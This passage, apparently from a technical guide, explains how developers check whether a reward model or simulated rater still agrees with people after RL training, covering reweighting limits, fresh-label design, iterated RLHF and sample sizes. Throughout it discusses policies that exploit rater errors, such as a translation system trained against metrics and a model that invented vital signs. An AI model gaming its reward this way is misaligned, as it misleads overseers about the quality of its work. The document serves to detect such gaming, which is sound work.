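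Even when these conditions hold, weighting loses precision because a few heavily weighted pairs dominate the average. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures the loss. For example, four labels with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 are equivalent to only about 1.6 equally weighted labels. In a large sample, the effective sample size divided by the number of labels approaches 1/C, where C is the same average squared weight used in the earlier limit on a rater's average error.

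Best-of-n allows an exact calculation. If u is an output's position in the rater's ranking, as in the earlier KL calculation, the weight is the density n·u^(n−1). The average squared weight is

∫₀¹ n²·u^(2n−2) du = n²/(2n − 1)

The effective share is therefore (2n − 1)/n² for single outputs and the square of that for pairs.

| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Effective share, single outputs | What 5,000 old pairs are worth |
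|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 75% | 2,813 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 44% | 957 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12% | 73 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.1% | 5 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.0% | 2 |

At 70% agreement, 73 pairs give a 95% interval of ±10.5 points, while 5,000 fresh pairs give ±1.3 points. After best-of-16 selection, matching the precision of 1,000 fresh pairs would take about 68,000 old pairs. Even this case is favorable, because every selected output came from the old policy and the developer needs only each output's rank, which can be estimated by sampling and scoring more of the old policy's answers.

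### How the requirement grows with KL divergence

Reinforcement learning has no such formula, but the KL divergence still limits how useful the old labels can be. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) uses the inequality exp(KL) ≤ 1 + χ², where 1 + χ² equals C. The effective share is therefore at most exp(−KL) for single outputs and exp(−2·KL) for pairs.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, reached a similar limit without relying on the variance. They proved that estimating an average under a new distribution from samples of an old one takes roughly exp(KL) samples. A much smaller sample usually misses the outputs that carry most of the weight. The result is sharp when the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average under the new distribution, which is the KL divergence. A pair of independent outputs has twice the divergence of one output,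 so pairs take roughly exp(2·KL) samples.

Reweighting begins to work at this size, but its estimates are not yet precise. For best-of-100, the threshold is about 1,400 pairs, yet even 5,000 reweighted pairs are only as informative as two unweighted ones. At n = 1,000 (a divergence of about 6 nats), the threshold is 136,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), which would require some 490 million pairs.

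Policies trained with reinforcement learning can move much further. Ackermann and colleagues plot the training of a one-billion-parameter summarizer on an axis that runs to 80 nats. At 20 nats, the threshold for pairs is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

The numbers become this large because the logarithm of the weight is a sum over tokens. An average difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of whole-sequence weights grows exponentially with length. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the log ratio between a model's first-turn and second-turn policies on competition mathematics. The ratio averaged 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, and the paper concludes that reweighting whole answers is infeasible.

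Researchers often limit the largest weights. One way is clipping, which replaces any weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes clipping as accepting some bias in return for less variance. Ackermann and colleagues went much further and raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that is a billion times more likely under the current policy counts only about 2% more.

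They used these weights to retrain the reward model on old labels as the policy changed. A stronger reward model judged the results, and the summarizer's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6%. But they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from a more recent policy. In a separate comparison with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and adding one retraining of the reward model raised it only to 68.6%. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the old labels covered the new outputs.

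The effective sample size can also be high when the holdout is missing outputs that the current policy often produces. In an example adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, the old policy produces a certain output once in 100,000 draws and the current policy produces it half the time. A holdout of 5,000 pairs has a 90% chance of not containing that output. All the pairs then have the same weight, so the effective sample size appears to be the full 5,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the variance estimated from a sample can look acceptable when the sample is still far too small. They suggest checking instead that the largest weight is a small share of the total, such as 1%, but acknowledge that this test also fails in cases like this one. The average weight before any rescaling is a better clue here, because it should be about 1 but is only 0.25 for these pairs.

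### Off-policy evaluation from logged human feedback

Reweighting works best when there are few possible outputs. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, asked whether labels on one model's responses could replace a new human study of another model. Their data are lists of K responses that people have put in order of preference. They define a policy's value as the probability that the response it ranks first is also people's favorite, and they estimate that value in three main ways:

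- The direct method fits a reward model to the human rankings and uses its predictions for the new policy.
- Inverse propensity scoring reweights the old results, as above.
- The doubly robust method starts from the reward model's predictions and adds a reweighted correction for its errors. It is unbiased if either the reward model or the weights are correct.

They also made extreme weights less common by weighting the set of responses instead of the ordered list, which one can do if people's favorite depends on which responses are in the list but not on their order. When people have ranked every possible response, all the weights equal 1. The same estimators would work for a rater's agreement with people if a(x, y, y′) replaced the match between the policy's first choice and people's first choice.

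In simulations with seven possible responses per prompt, the doubly robust method with set weights was always among the best at ranking policies. When the researchers made the reward model less accurate, the direct method did worse than reweighting, while the doubly robust methods were less affected. They then used 500 real prompts, each with seven stored responses from popular language models. Phi-3 was the old policy, and the new policies were blends of Phi-3 and Llama 3. For lists of more than two responses, reweighting by sets had the lowest error. With only two responses, the direct method did well because most preferences were close to even, so a constant guess of 50% was nearly right.

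These results are encouraging, but the problem was much easier than the developer's. Phi-3 and Llama 3 only supplied probabilities for the seven stored responses, so a new policy could never produce a response that wasn't in the log. The dataset also comes from a project on AI feedback, so humans may not have made its rankings. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses real users' ratings, but the policies it evaluates choose a tool and a style for each turn, not the wording. With so few options, at most 0.29% of the weights exceeded the limit of 50.

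Landesberg and Narayan tried reweighting on open-ended text. They used Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 4,961 Arena prompts to evaluate four other configurations, with GPT-4.1 nano as the rater and GPT-5 as a stand-in judge. For a larger Llama model, the effective sample size was 0.7% of those answers, or about 35. For a changed system prompt, it was 0.6%. It reached only 26% even for a copy of the original model with a different random seed, where every weight should have been 1, so the computed probabilities were evidently unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80% for every configuration, but the reweighted estimates still put pairs of configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

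In the alternative method, each configuration wrote new answers, and the rater, with its scores calibrated to GPT-5's judgments, scored them. This method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. But it depends on the rater's scores meaning the same thing for new outputs as for old ones, and a developer validating a rater doesn't know whether they do.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure of reweighting partly to poor coverage. To measure coverage, they take the 90% of a configuration's own answers with the highest average probability per token, then calculate what share of the logged answers fall within the same range. They advise against reweighting when coverage is below 70%. It was 19% for the larger Llama model and 26% for a configuration designed to give unhelpful answers. Yet the rater's calibrated scores were accurate on average for the larger model, while for the unhelpful configuration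 they were 0.31 too high on a 0-to-1 scale. Low coverage shows that the old labels provide little evidence about the new outputs, but it doesn't show whether the rater judges those outputs badly.

### When to collect fresh labels

No one has established thresholds for when these checks should trigger fresh labeling. The following rule is a judgment, and a developer with more at stake should make it stricter. Collect fresh labels if any one of these is true:

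1. The holdout's effective sample size for the current policy is below 200 pairs. At 75% agreement, 200 pairs already leave an uncertainty of ±6 points.
2. A classifier tells old outputs from current ones more than 60% of the time on unseen prompts, and reading the outputs shows that the change is more than cosmetic.
3. More than 5% of current outputs are longer than 99% of the holdout's, or have a format that hardly occurs there.
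4. Independently trained raters agree with one another at least five points less often on current pairs than on old ones.

For a holdout of 5,000 pairs, a KL divergence above 1.6 nats meets the first condition, so the developer need not calculate any weights. Best-of-9 selection falls just short of meeting the condition, and best-of-10 meets it. Most sustained reinforcement learning will meet it too, so old labels remain usable only for light selection, small updates and policies that nobody has optimized against the rater. A higher rater score is not one of the conditions because successful training also raises the score.

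A policy trained against the rater needs some fresh labels before release even if it meets none of these conditions. This is because training selects for outputs the rater overrates, and a shared error can leave every check unchanged. During a long run, the developer should also collect fresh labels at regular intervals. Each round will show which checks moved before fidelity fell, and the developer can use that record to replace these thresholds.

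## Collecting fresh human judgments on current outputs

Fresh labels directly measure A(new), the rater's agreement with people on the current policy's outputs, but only if the developer samples the outputs fairly and keeps the human judgments independent of the rater. Several common shortcuts break one of these conditions and usually make the rater look better than it is.

### Choosing the checkpoint and the prompts

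The developer first saves a checkpoint of the policy, along with the rater version and sampling settings. Labeling takes days or weeks and training may continue in the meantime, so the results apply to the saved checkpoint, which may no longer be the latest. Before a release, the developer tests the release candidate. Developers often pick the candidate because the rater scored it highest, which adds a little more selection for the rater's errors, and testing the candidate captures that effect.

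The outputs should come from the process that the decision concerns. If a product generates eight answers and shows users the one the simulated rater scores highest, people should judge answers selected in the same way. If the decision is whether training can continue, people should judge outputs generated with the training settings.

The choice of prompts also depends on the question. The holdout's prompts allow a direct comparison with the old results. Recent user prompts show how well the rater judges the work the policy will do after release. Prompts from the policy's training set may show the most exploitation, because training directly adjusted the policy's answers to them. One batch can include all three kinds if the developer samples each source at random and reports its results separately. Using only one pair per prompt avoids the correlated errors that widen a holdout's confidence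 interval.

### Choosing the pairs

A pair can set the current policy's answer against a baseline's, or against another answer from the current policy.

Human judgments of paired current and baseline answers test whether the claimed gain is real. Suppose the rater prefers the current policy's answer on 70% of prompts, but people prefer it on 58%. The policy has improved, but people put it only 8 percentage points above an even split, while the rater puts it 20 points above. The baseline can be the previous release or the policy before training, and keeping the same one makes successive batches comparable. But a fixed baseline becomes less informative as the policy improves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the policy's score by 0.5 increases its win rate from 50% to 62% if it starts out equal to the baseline, but only from 95% to 97% if its score is already 3 higher. The developer should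 then move to a stronger baseline and include both baselines in one batch to connect the old results with the new.

Comparing the rater's preferences with people's on pairs of current answers tests whether the rater can still guide training, because GRPO and similar algorithms learn from the differences between such answers. In the example above, the rater might agree with people on only 52% of current pairs, while two people agree with each other on 71%. Training against the rater has produced a real gain, but the policy would learn almost nothing useful from further training. However, if the rater overrates all the current policy's answers equally, only the baseline comparison will reveal the error.

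Each kind of pair should have its own human benchmark, and the new labelers should have the same response options as the people who labeled the holdout. Lambert describes a five-point preference scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. If the holdout labelers had to choose but the new ones can declare a tie, the hardest pairs may drop out of the new agreement figure, making it look better than the old one.

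### Random pairs and the rater's favorites

A random sample of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of agreement, but it contains few of the outputs that the rater scores highest, which it is most likely to overrate. The developer can label extra pairs from this group and then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

One way is to sample 20 answers to each prompt and have the rater score them all, which takes no human time. Twenty answers form 190 possible pairs, and 19 of those, or 10%, contain the top-scoring answer. (With n answers the share is 2/n, and the developer should break ties at random.) Suppose people label 400 pairs that contain the rater's favorite and 600 that don't, and agree with the rater on 55% of the first group and 72% of the second. Each group counts according to its share of all pairs:

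A(new) = 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 72% = 70.3%

Without the weights, the average over the 1,000 labeled pairs would be 65.2%, which understates the rater's agreement on the policy's ordinary outputs. The extra labels narrow the uncertainty for the rater's favorites to ±4.9 points. A purely random sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 such pairs, giving ±9.8 points. The overall figure is slightly less precise with the extra labels, at ±3.3 points instead of ±2.8.

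A rater without exploitable flaws should agree with humans more often on pairs that contain its favorite, because the gap between the two scores is wider. In the earlier example with purely random errors, agreement would be about 91% on those pairs, versus 80% overall. If agreement is lower on these pairs than on the rest, as it is here, the top-scoring answers probably share something that the rater overrates, and someone should read them.

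Other sampling rules can be useful, but they give up the unbiased estimate. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems each year using human judges. For the 2025 round, the organizers picked the half of the test texts on which the systems' translations differed most (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). This saves labels when the aim is to rank systems, because people learn little from comparing near-identical translations. But the resulting scores don't estimate how well a system translates a typical text, and a developer who labeled only the most varied pairs could not recover A(new) from those labels.

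### Blinding and order

Labelers should not know which model wrote an answer, which answer is newer or how the simulated rater judged either. Someone who knows an answer comes from the new model may favor it, or may look harder for faults. The developer should put the two answers in random order, so that a habit of choosing the first one doesn't help either model. Each labeling session should also mix old and current outputs. WMT's organizers similarly mixed systems in 2025, when each task of about an hour went to a single annotator but contained translations from several systems, so a strict annotator lowered the scores of all of them.

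The interface can reveal a model's identity even when its name is hidden. Lambert notes that people may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast, so both answers should appear at the same speed. The developer should remove any text in which a model names itself but leave the answer's formatting and length unchanged, because the policy may have learned both in training and users will see them. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may reward an answer for agreeing with them. For validation, it is safer to have someone else judge the answers.

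Asking people to correct the rater's verdict seems quicker than having them judge unaided, but may make them more likely to agree with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested a similar arrangement with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part of the experiment, workers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 tags, with five people tagging each quote. One group worked unaided, while the others saw tags suggested by GPT-4. A majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's tags when working unaided and 81–87% when shown the suggestions, depending on how the interface presented them.

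GPT-4 looked much more accurate when it was scored against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed tags and wrongly added ones, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels, even though GPT-4's tags were the same in both cases. One tag, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, applied to four quotes in the unaided workers' labels and 19 in the labels of workers who saw suggestions.

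The usual safeguards would not have caught this. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent it, and the failure rate on comprehension checks didn't change significantly. Agreement among the workers also increased. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to up to 38% with them, so the human benchmark would have improved along with the model's score. The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them reported more confidence in their answers.

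The effect on preference labels could be smaller, because tagging conversations is more ambiguous than choosing the better of two answers, and because Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, who may be harder to sway. But the effect is easy to avoid. If people's comments on the rater's reasoning would be useful, the developer can record each person's verdict before showing them the rater's.

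Quality control can also compromise the independence of human labels. Lambert says teams can expect to discard a larger share of a new vendor's early batches because of quality problems. Suppose the simulated rater agrees with people on 700 of 1,000 pairs, and the developer discards 100 labels as careless after noticing that they contradict the rater. Agreement rises from 70% to 78% (700 of 900), although the rater hasn't changed. Whoever removes bad labels should therefore do so before seeing the rater's verdicts, using evidence such as implausibly fast responses.

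### Anchor items

If agreement is lower on a fresh batch than on the holdout, the policy's outputs may have changed, or the labeling may have. The vendor may have hired different labelers, or the same labelers may have become stricter about long answers. The developer can distinguish a change in outputs from a change in labeling by using anchor items, which are pairs from the holdout mixed into the new batch. They are left unmarked so that labelers judge them like any other pair.

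Suppose a batch contains 400 anchors, current answers to the same prompts, and current answers to recent prompts. The same version of the rater judges every item.

| Outputs | Prompts | Labelers | Agreement with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Original | 78% |
| Old (the anchors) | Old | New | 74% |
| Current | Old | New | 67% |
| Current | Recent | New | 65% |

Agreement fell 13 points in total. The first two rows cover identical pairs with identical verdicts from the simulated rater, so the 4-point difference between them comes from the human judges. The next 7 points come from the outputs, and the last 2 from the prompts. Without the anchors, the developer would have attributed 11 points to the outputs instead of 7.

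This method needs many anchors. Suppose the new labelers disagree with the original ones on 100 of the 400 anchors, and the simulated rater matches the original label on 58 of these and the new label on 42. That difference of 16 pairs is the 4-point fall, but its 95% interval is ±4.9 points, so the labelers' standards may not have changed at all. The 7 points attributed to the outputs have an interval of about ±6.3.

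Anchors can also mislead if the developer chooses or labels them differently from the rest. If the original label was a majority vote and the new one is a single person's choice, agreement will probably fall even if standards haven't changed. If the developer picks only pairs on which the original labelers were unanimous, some of those pairs will have been unanimous by luck, and the new labels will look worse by comparison. Choosing anchors at random and collecting the same number of votes as before avoids both problems. The developer must still assume that labelers whose standards have changed apply the new standards equally to old and current outputs. That may be false if, for example, they have become stricter about length and only the current outputs are long.

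WMT uses a related device within a single round. In 2025, every annotator for a language completed the same "control task", so the organizers can model how strict and how reliable each annotator is. The correlation between annotators on these tasks ranged from 0.17 for translations into Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues say they dropped an older quality check because it was expensive and unreliable. The control tasks only compare people in the same year, so finding out whether one year's annotators are stricter than the previous year's would require anchors carried over from earlier rounds.

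### When to collect a batch

At a minimum, a developer can collect one batch of human judgments per release. This tests the policy that users will get, but the result comes too late to save the computing time if the simulated rater became inaccurate early in training.

Collecting judgments at fixed points during training finds problems sooner. By the earlier limit on reweighting, 1,000 fresh pairs count as at most about 200 once the policy has moved 0.8 nats beyond the checkpoint that produced them. Few teams could label often enough to stay within that distance, so the collection points have to be further apart. They could be evenly spaced in the square root of the KL divergence, for example at 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows a simple curve when plotted against this square root, and even spacing would help the developer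 see where the curve turns. The step size should depend on how far the policy is likely to move during the run.

A batch can also be triggered by an event, such as a classifier beginning to distinguish current outputs from old ones. Labelers are hard to get at short notice, particularly for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a developer who plans to rely on triggers should reserve some labeling time in advance. The developer should also save the checkpoint at which the trigger occurred, so that the labels describe that policy and not a later one. A sensible plan includes a batch for every release, a few scheduled batches in each long run and some reserved labeling time for triggers.

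Experiments with repeated labeling support collecting judgments more than once. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) alternated between labeling the latest policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. They used a larger reward model in place of human raters and compared its scores with the retrained model's throughout. In every round, the two score distributions at first moved closer together as the policy trained, then moved apart again once the policy went beyond the outputs covered by the latest labels. Comparing only the mean scores would have missed some of the difference.

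### Turning each batch into the next holdout

Fresh labels are valuable for both training and testing, but, like any holdout, they can't validly test a rater that has learned from them. The same is true of a prompted judge if the developer rewrote its instructions after reading the pairs it got wrong.

The solution is to test first and train afterward. When a batch arrives, the developer measures the current rater's agreement on all of it before anyone uses it to improve the rater. The developer then splits the batch by prompt. Most of it goes into training the next rater, and the rest becomes the holdout for choosing among versions of that rater. When another batch arrives, the old holdout joins the training data. With 1,000 pairs per batch, the first three rounds could look like this:

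| Round | Fresh test | Training data for the next rater | Holdout for the next rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rater 1 on all of batch 1 | 700 pairs from batch 1 | 300 pairs from batch 1 |
| 2 | Rater 2 on all of batch 2 | All of batch 1, 700 pairs from batch 2 | 300 pairs from batch 2 |
| 3 | Rater 3 on all of batch 3 | All of batches 1 and 2, 700 pairs from batch 3 | 300 pairs from batch 3 |

Every label is eventually used for training, and each simulated rater is tested on a complete batch that it wasn't trained on. Pairs from the oversampled group should keep their weights when they move into a holdout. Anchors should stay out of the rotation permanently, because training the rater on their original labels would raise its agreement with those labels and make the new labelers appear to have changed when they hadn't.

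Developers adopted repeated collection early, mainly to keep their reward models accurate. In 2022, Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly every week with new human comparisons. Wolf and colleagues call this the first use of the iterated approach and say it was meant to fix weaknesses that Bai and colleagues attributed to a lack of data on high-scoring outputs. Touvron, Martin and colleagues reported in *Llama 2* (2023) that Meta also collected weekly batches for its Llama 2 chat models. They explained that a reward model's accuracy can decline quickly if it doesn't see outputs from the newest policy, so they gathered preferences on the latest version before each new round of tuning. They also held out 1,000 examples from each batch as a test set, much as in the scheme above. Lambert counts 14 stages in that collection.

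Wolf and colleagues tested whether the next rater should be trained on the newest labels alone or on older ones too. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and labels on answers to 1,000 prompts per round. Training the reward model on the data from every round gave the best results, particularly when the policy was 50 to 200 nats from its starting point. Using only the latest round, or a mixed sample of the same size as one round, did somewhat worse. By the fourth round, the combined data contained four times as many labels, which probably explains most of its advantage. At equal size, mixing old and new labels was only slightly better than using new labels alone. Old labels are therefore worth keeping for training even when they are no longer valid for testing.

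All three methods were much better than a single round. Beyond about 200 nats, policies from the first round received negative scores from the stand-in for people, while those from the fourth round stayed positive. The improvements became smaller after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting each round of policy training from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered despite the retrained reward models, so correcting a rater with fresh labels may not correct a policy that has already learned from the rater's mistakes.

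The models were very small, and the stand-in reward model labeled everything consistently, so human labels may produce smaller gains. Better evidence from current practice is scarce. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is also unknown, so it is unclear how often the largest developers still collect human labels on their newest policies, or whether they set any aside for testing.

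### Yearly human judgments in machine translation

Machine translation has a much fuller public record. Researchers have long used automatic metrics, many of them models trained to predict human quality scores, and some now train translation systems to score well on these metrics. Each year, WMT compares the metrics' rankings with new human judgments of that year's systems on new texts. According to WMT (2026), the current round also includes human evaluation of the systems.

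Before the human results for 2024 were ready, the organizers warned in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024) that systems trained with certain metrics would get artificially high scores from those metrics. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) cautioned that the automatic ranking might favor systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. They said the human ranking would replace the automatic one.

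The human results for 2025 differed considerably. For most languages, the automatic ranking combined two LLM judges with three trained metrics. It put the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also evaluated. Its developers had trained it with GRPO against a larger version of one of those metrics and an LLM judge of the same design as the two in the ranking. People marked the errors in each translation and scored it, from 0 to 100 for most languages. The table shows six of the 15 pairs. The ranks are ranges because some systems were too close to separate, and a human translator is ranked alongside the systems.

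| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank according to people | Its human score | Best system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Across all 15 language pairs, the system's range of human ranks included first place only for Italian and Korean. The top of that range was first or second place for seven pairs, and the system still won 10 pairs among systems restricted to small, openly available models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, although the metrics had ranked it lower for nearly every language.

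Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on similar metrics may explain the discrepancy. They saw comparable shifts for other systems, at least some of which had also used metrics in training or selection. But nobody evaluated the same system without that training, so this was not a controlled comparison. The Arabic result probably has another cause. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that metrics without information about the target language are likely to miss. Several other systems also scored below 4 on Arabic, so this looks more like a general weakness of the metrics than a flaw that one system learned to exploit. Only the human judgments showed how large the problem was.

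Stronger evidence against relying on a second automated rater comes from a study of selection without training. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) used metrics to choose among a model's candidate translations, a procedure similar to best-of-n. In four cases, people rated the chosen translations significantly worse than those from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step. Metrics not used in the selection had rated the chosen translations significantly better. People did prefer the chosen translations when the selection combined several metrics. Earlier studies had found that selection with a single metric also improved human ratings, so the damage is not inevitable.

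WMT receives too many systems for people to judge them all, so the organizers use the automatic ranking to choose about 18 per language pair, reserving eight places for the best of the small open systems. People may never see a system that they would like but that the metrics underrate. A developer who sends people only the checkpoint that the rater scores highest takes the same risk. Including an earlier checkpoint with a lower score would show whether people prefer it. If they do, later training has probably made the policy worse.

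## How many fresh labels are needed and what they cost

The number of fresh labels a developer needs depends on whether the aim is to estimate the rater's agreement with people, detect a drop in that agreement or find a rare failure. Because this number doesn't depend on the policy's size or training cost, labels are a minor expense in a large training run but may be the main expense in a small one.

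### Sample sizes

To estimate an agreement rate p to within a margin E with 95% confidence, the developer needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

For 80% agreement and a margin of 3 points, the developer needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or 683 pairs. The developer doesn't know the agreement rate in advance and should allow for a lower one. The same margin requires 897 pairs at 70% agreement and 1,068 at 50%, the worst case. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs needed.

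Detecting a large fall takes fewer labels than estimating agreement precisely. The number of pairs in each of the two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a fall of the stated size, to 80%. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 pairs per group. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 pairs per group.

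One group can be an existing holdout if anchor items show no change in the labelers' standards. With 5,000 pairs in the holdout, the fresh batch needs only about 170 pairs to detect the 10-point fall. Testing several checkpoints requires more pairs, because five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the false-alarm chance to 1% per test solves this but raises the requirement from 290 pairs per group to about 430.

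For rare failures, a developer can use the rule of three. After finding no failures in n outputs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If failures occur at rate f, the chance that n outputs contain none is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. Finding no failures in 1,000 outputs therefore gives an upper limit of about 0.3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with no failures. The rule assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit is about 6/n.

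Selection makes some failures more common, so far fewer fresh labels are needed to find them. In the clinical-notes experiment described earlier, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. Fifteen notes from the trained model would have a 96% chance of including at least one such note, compared with 21% for fifteen from the untrained model.

### More pairs or more people per pair

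A developer who can afford 1,000 judgments could have one person judge each of 1,000 pairs, or ten people judge each of 100. For N pairs with K people each, the variance of the estimated agreement rate is

variance = V(pairs)/N + V(people)/(N × K)

V(pairs) measures how much the rater's agreement with people varies from one pair to another, and V(people) measures how much people vary on the same pair. If the total number of judgments, N × K, is fixed, more people per pair means fewer pairs. The V(pairs) term then grows while the V(people) term stays the same, so one person per pair gives the narrowest interval. For example, if agreement is 75% and a third of the variance comes from differences between pairs, one person on each of 1,000 pairs gives an interval of ±2.7 points. Five people on each of 200 pairs give ±4.1, and ten on each of 100 give ±5.4.

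*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this with real ratings. For the same number of ratings, studies that collected one rating per document ranked systems more consistently than studies that collected two ratings per document on half as many documents.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to recommend the opposite. It concludes that 1,000 or fewer annotations can be enough to compare two models reliably, usually with more than ten people labeling each item. The researchers simulated human answers using distributions fitted to five sets of real labels. Model A answered exactly as people do, while model B's answers came from a blend of 70% human answers and 30% noise. They looked for the smallest number of annotations needed to show that A was better than B at the 5% significance level.

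The result depended on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy compares only the most common human and model answers, while total variation compares the full distributions of answers.

| Labels | Annotations for accuracy (people per item) | Annotations for total variation (people per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
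| Offensive text | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

The recommendation of more than ten people per item therefore comes mostly from measures of the spread of opinion. For accuracy, one or two people per item worked best on four of the five sets. Korn and Welty (2026) likewise say in *Building better AI benchmarks* that three to five people per item are often too few to capture disagreement, but that adding items helps more than adding people when the goal is to match the majority.

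Pairwise agreement resembles accuracy, so a developer measuring it should usually collect one judgment per pair. Many judgments per pair are useful for other questions, such as whether people divide 60–40 on a pair when a reward model predicts that split. The 30% blend of noise in the simulation is a fairly large defect, and smaller differences between models take more annotations to detect. Pandita and colleagues tried only one kind of noise and did not test their recommendations by collecting new labels.

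The human benchmark still requires second judgments on some pairs. Two hundred second judgments are enough to estimate a human agreement rate of 70% to within about 6 points.

The number of labelers also affects how much information the labels contain. Someone who is strict about length will apply that standard to every pair, so 100 labels from one person contain less information than 100 labels from 100 people. If each person judges m pairs and any two judgments by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, just as it is for several pairs from one prompt. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 judgments from ten people contain about as much information as 500 independent ones, while 1,000 from fifty people contain about as much as 840.

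*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on the toxic-comment data, where the same people had labeled comments in batches of 20. In its simulation, 500 annotations were enough to tell the two models apart by accuracy when it ignored who had labeled what, but 2,500 were needed when it kept the batches intact. Developers should ask vendors for an anonymous identifier for each labeler, because they can't calculate the effect without one.

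### Prices

Published prices are scarce. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of training from human feedback and gives contract totals, not prices per label. A small contract costs about $500,000 and typically delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. Vendors often discount the first batches, so a trial order may understate the later price.

In a clinical study in Rwanda, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, human evaluation on one judgment task cost $9.17 per query, and model judges reduced the cost 75-fold, to about 12 cents. That saving doesn't account for the human labels needed to validate the model judges.

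A developer can estimate the price of fresh labels from the time per judgment, the hourly pay and the vendor's markup. The rates below are assumptions, not vendor quotes, and a short pilot with the developer's own prompts would give better ones.

| Labelers | Minutes per pair | Hourly pay | Markup | Price per judgment | Price of 683 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3 | $15 | 33% | $1.00 | $683 |
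| Trained labelers | 6 | $40 | 50% | $6.00 | $4,098 |
| Subject experts | 15 | $100 | 50% | $37.50 | $25,613 |

The Rwandan figure falls between the last two rows. Reading time affects the price of a label as much as pay does, and training often makes answers longer. If the current policy's answers take twice as long to read as the old policy's, each label costs twice as much.

The cheapest labelers are not always suitable. Crowdworkers can say which of two holiday plans they prefer, but they may miss a wrong drug dose, and a simulated rater that catches it would then appear to disagree with people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that crowdworkers whose judgments differ from the desired ones are also biased raters, and their labels need correcting just as a model's do.

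### Delay

Expert labels are also hard to collect repeatedly. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate language models on executives' decisions, notes that adding newer models gets harder as an organization loses access to the original experts. The organization may eventually have to repeat the whole study. A developer who plans to test several checkpoints should therefore arrange at the start for the same experts to judge all of them.

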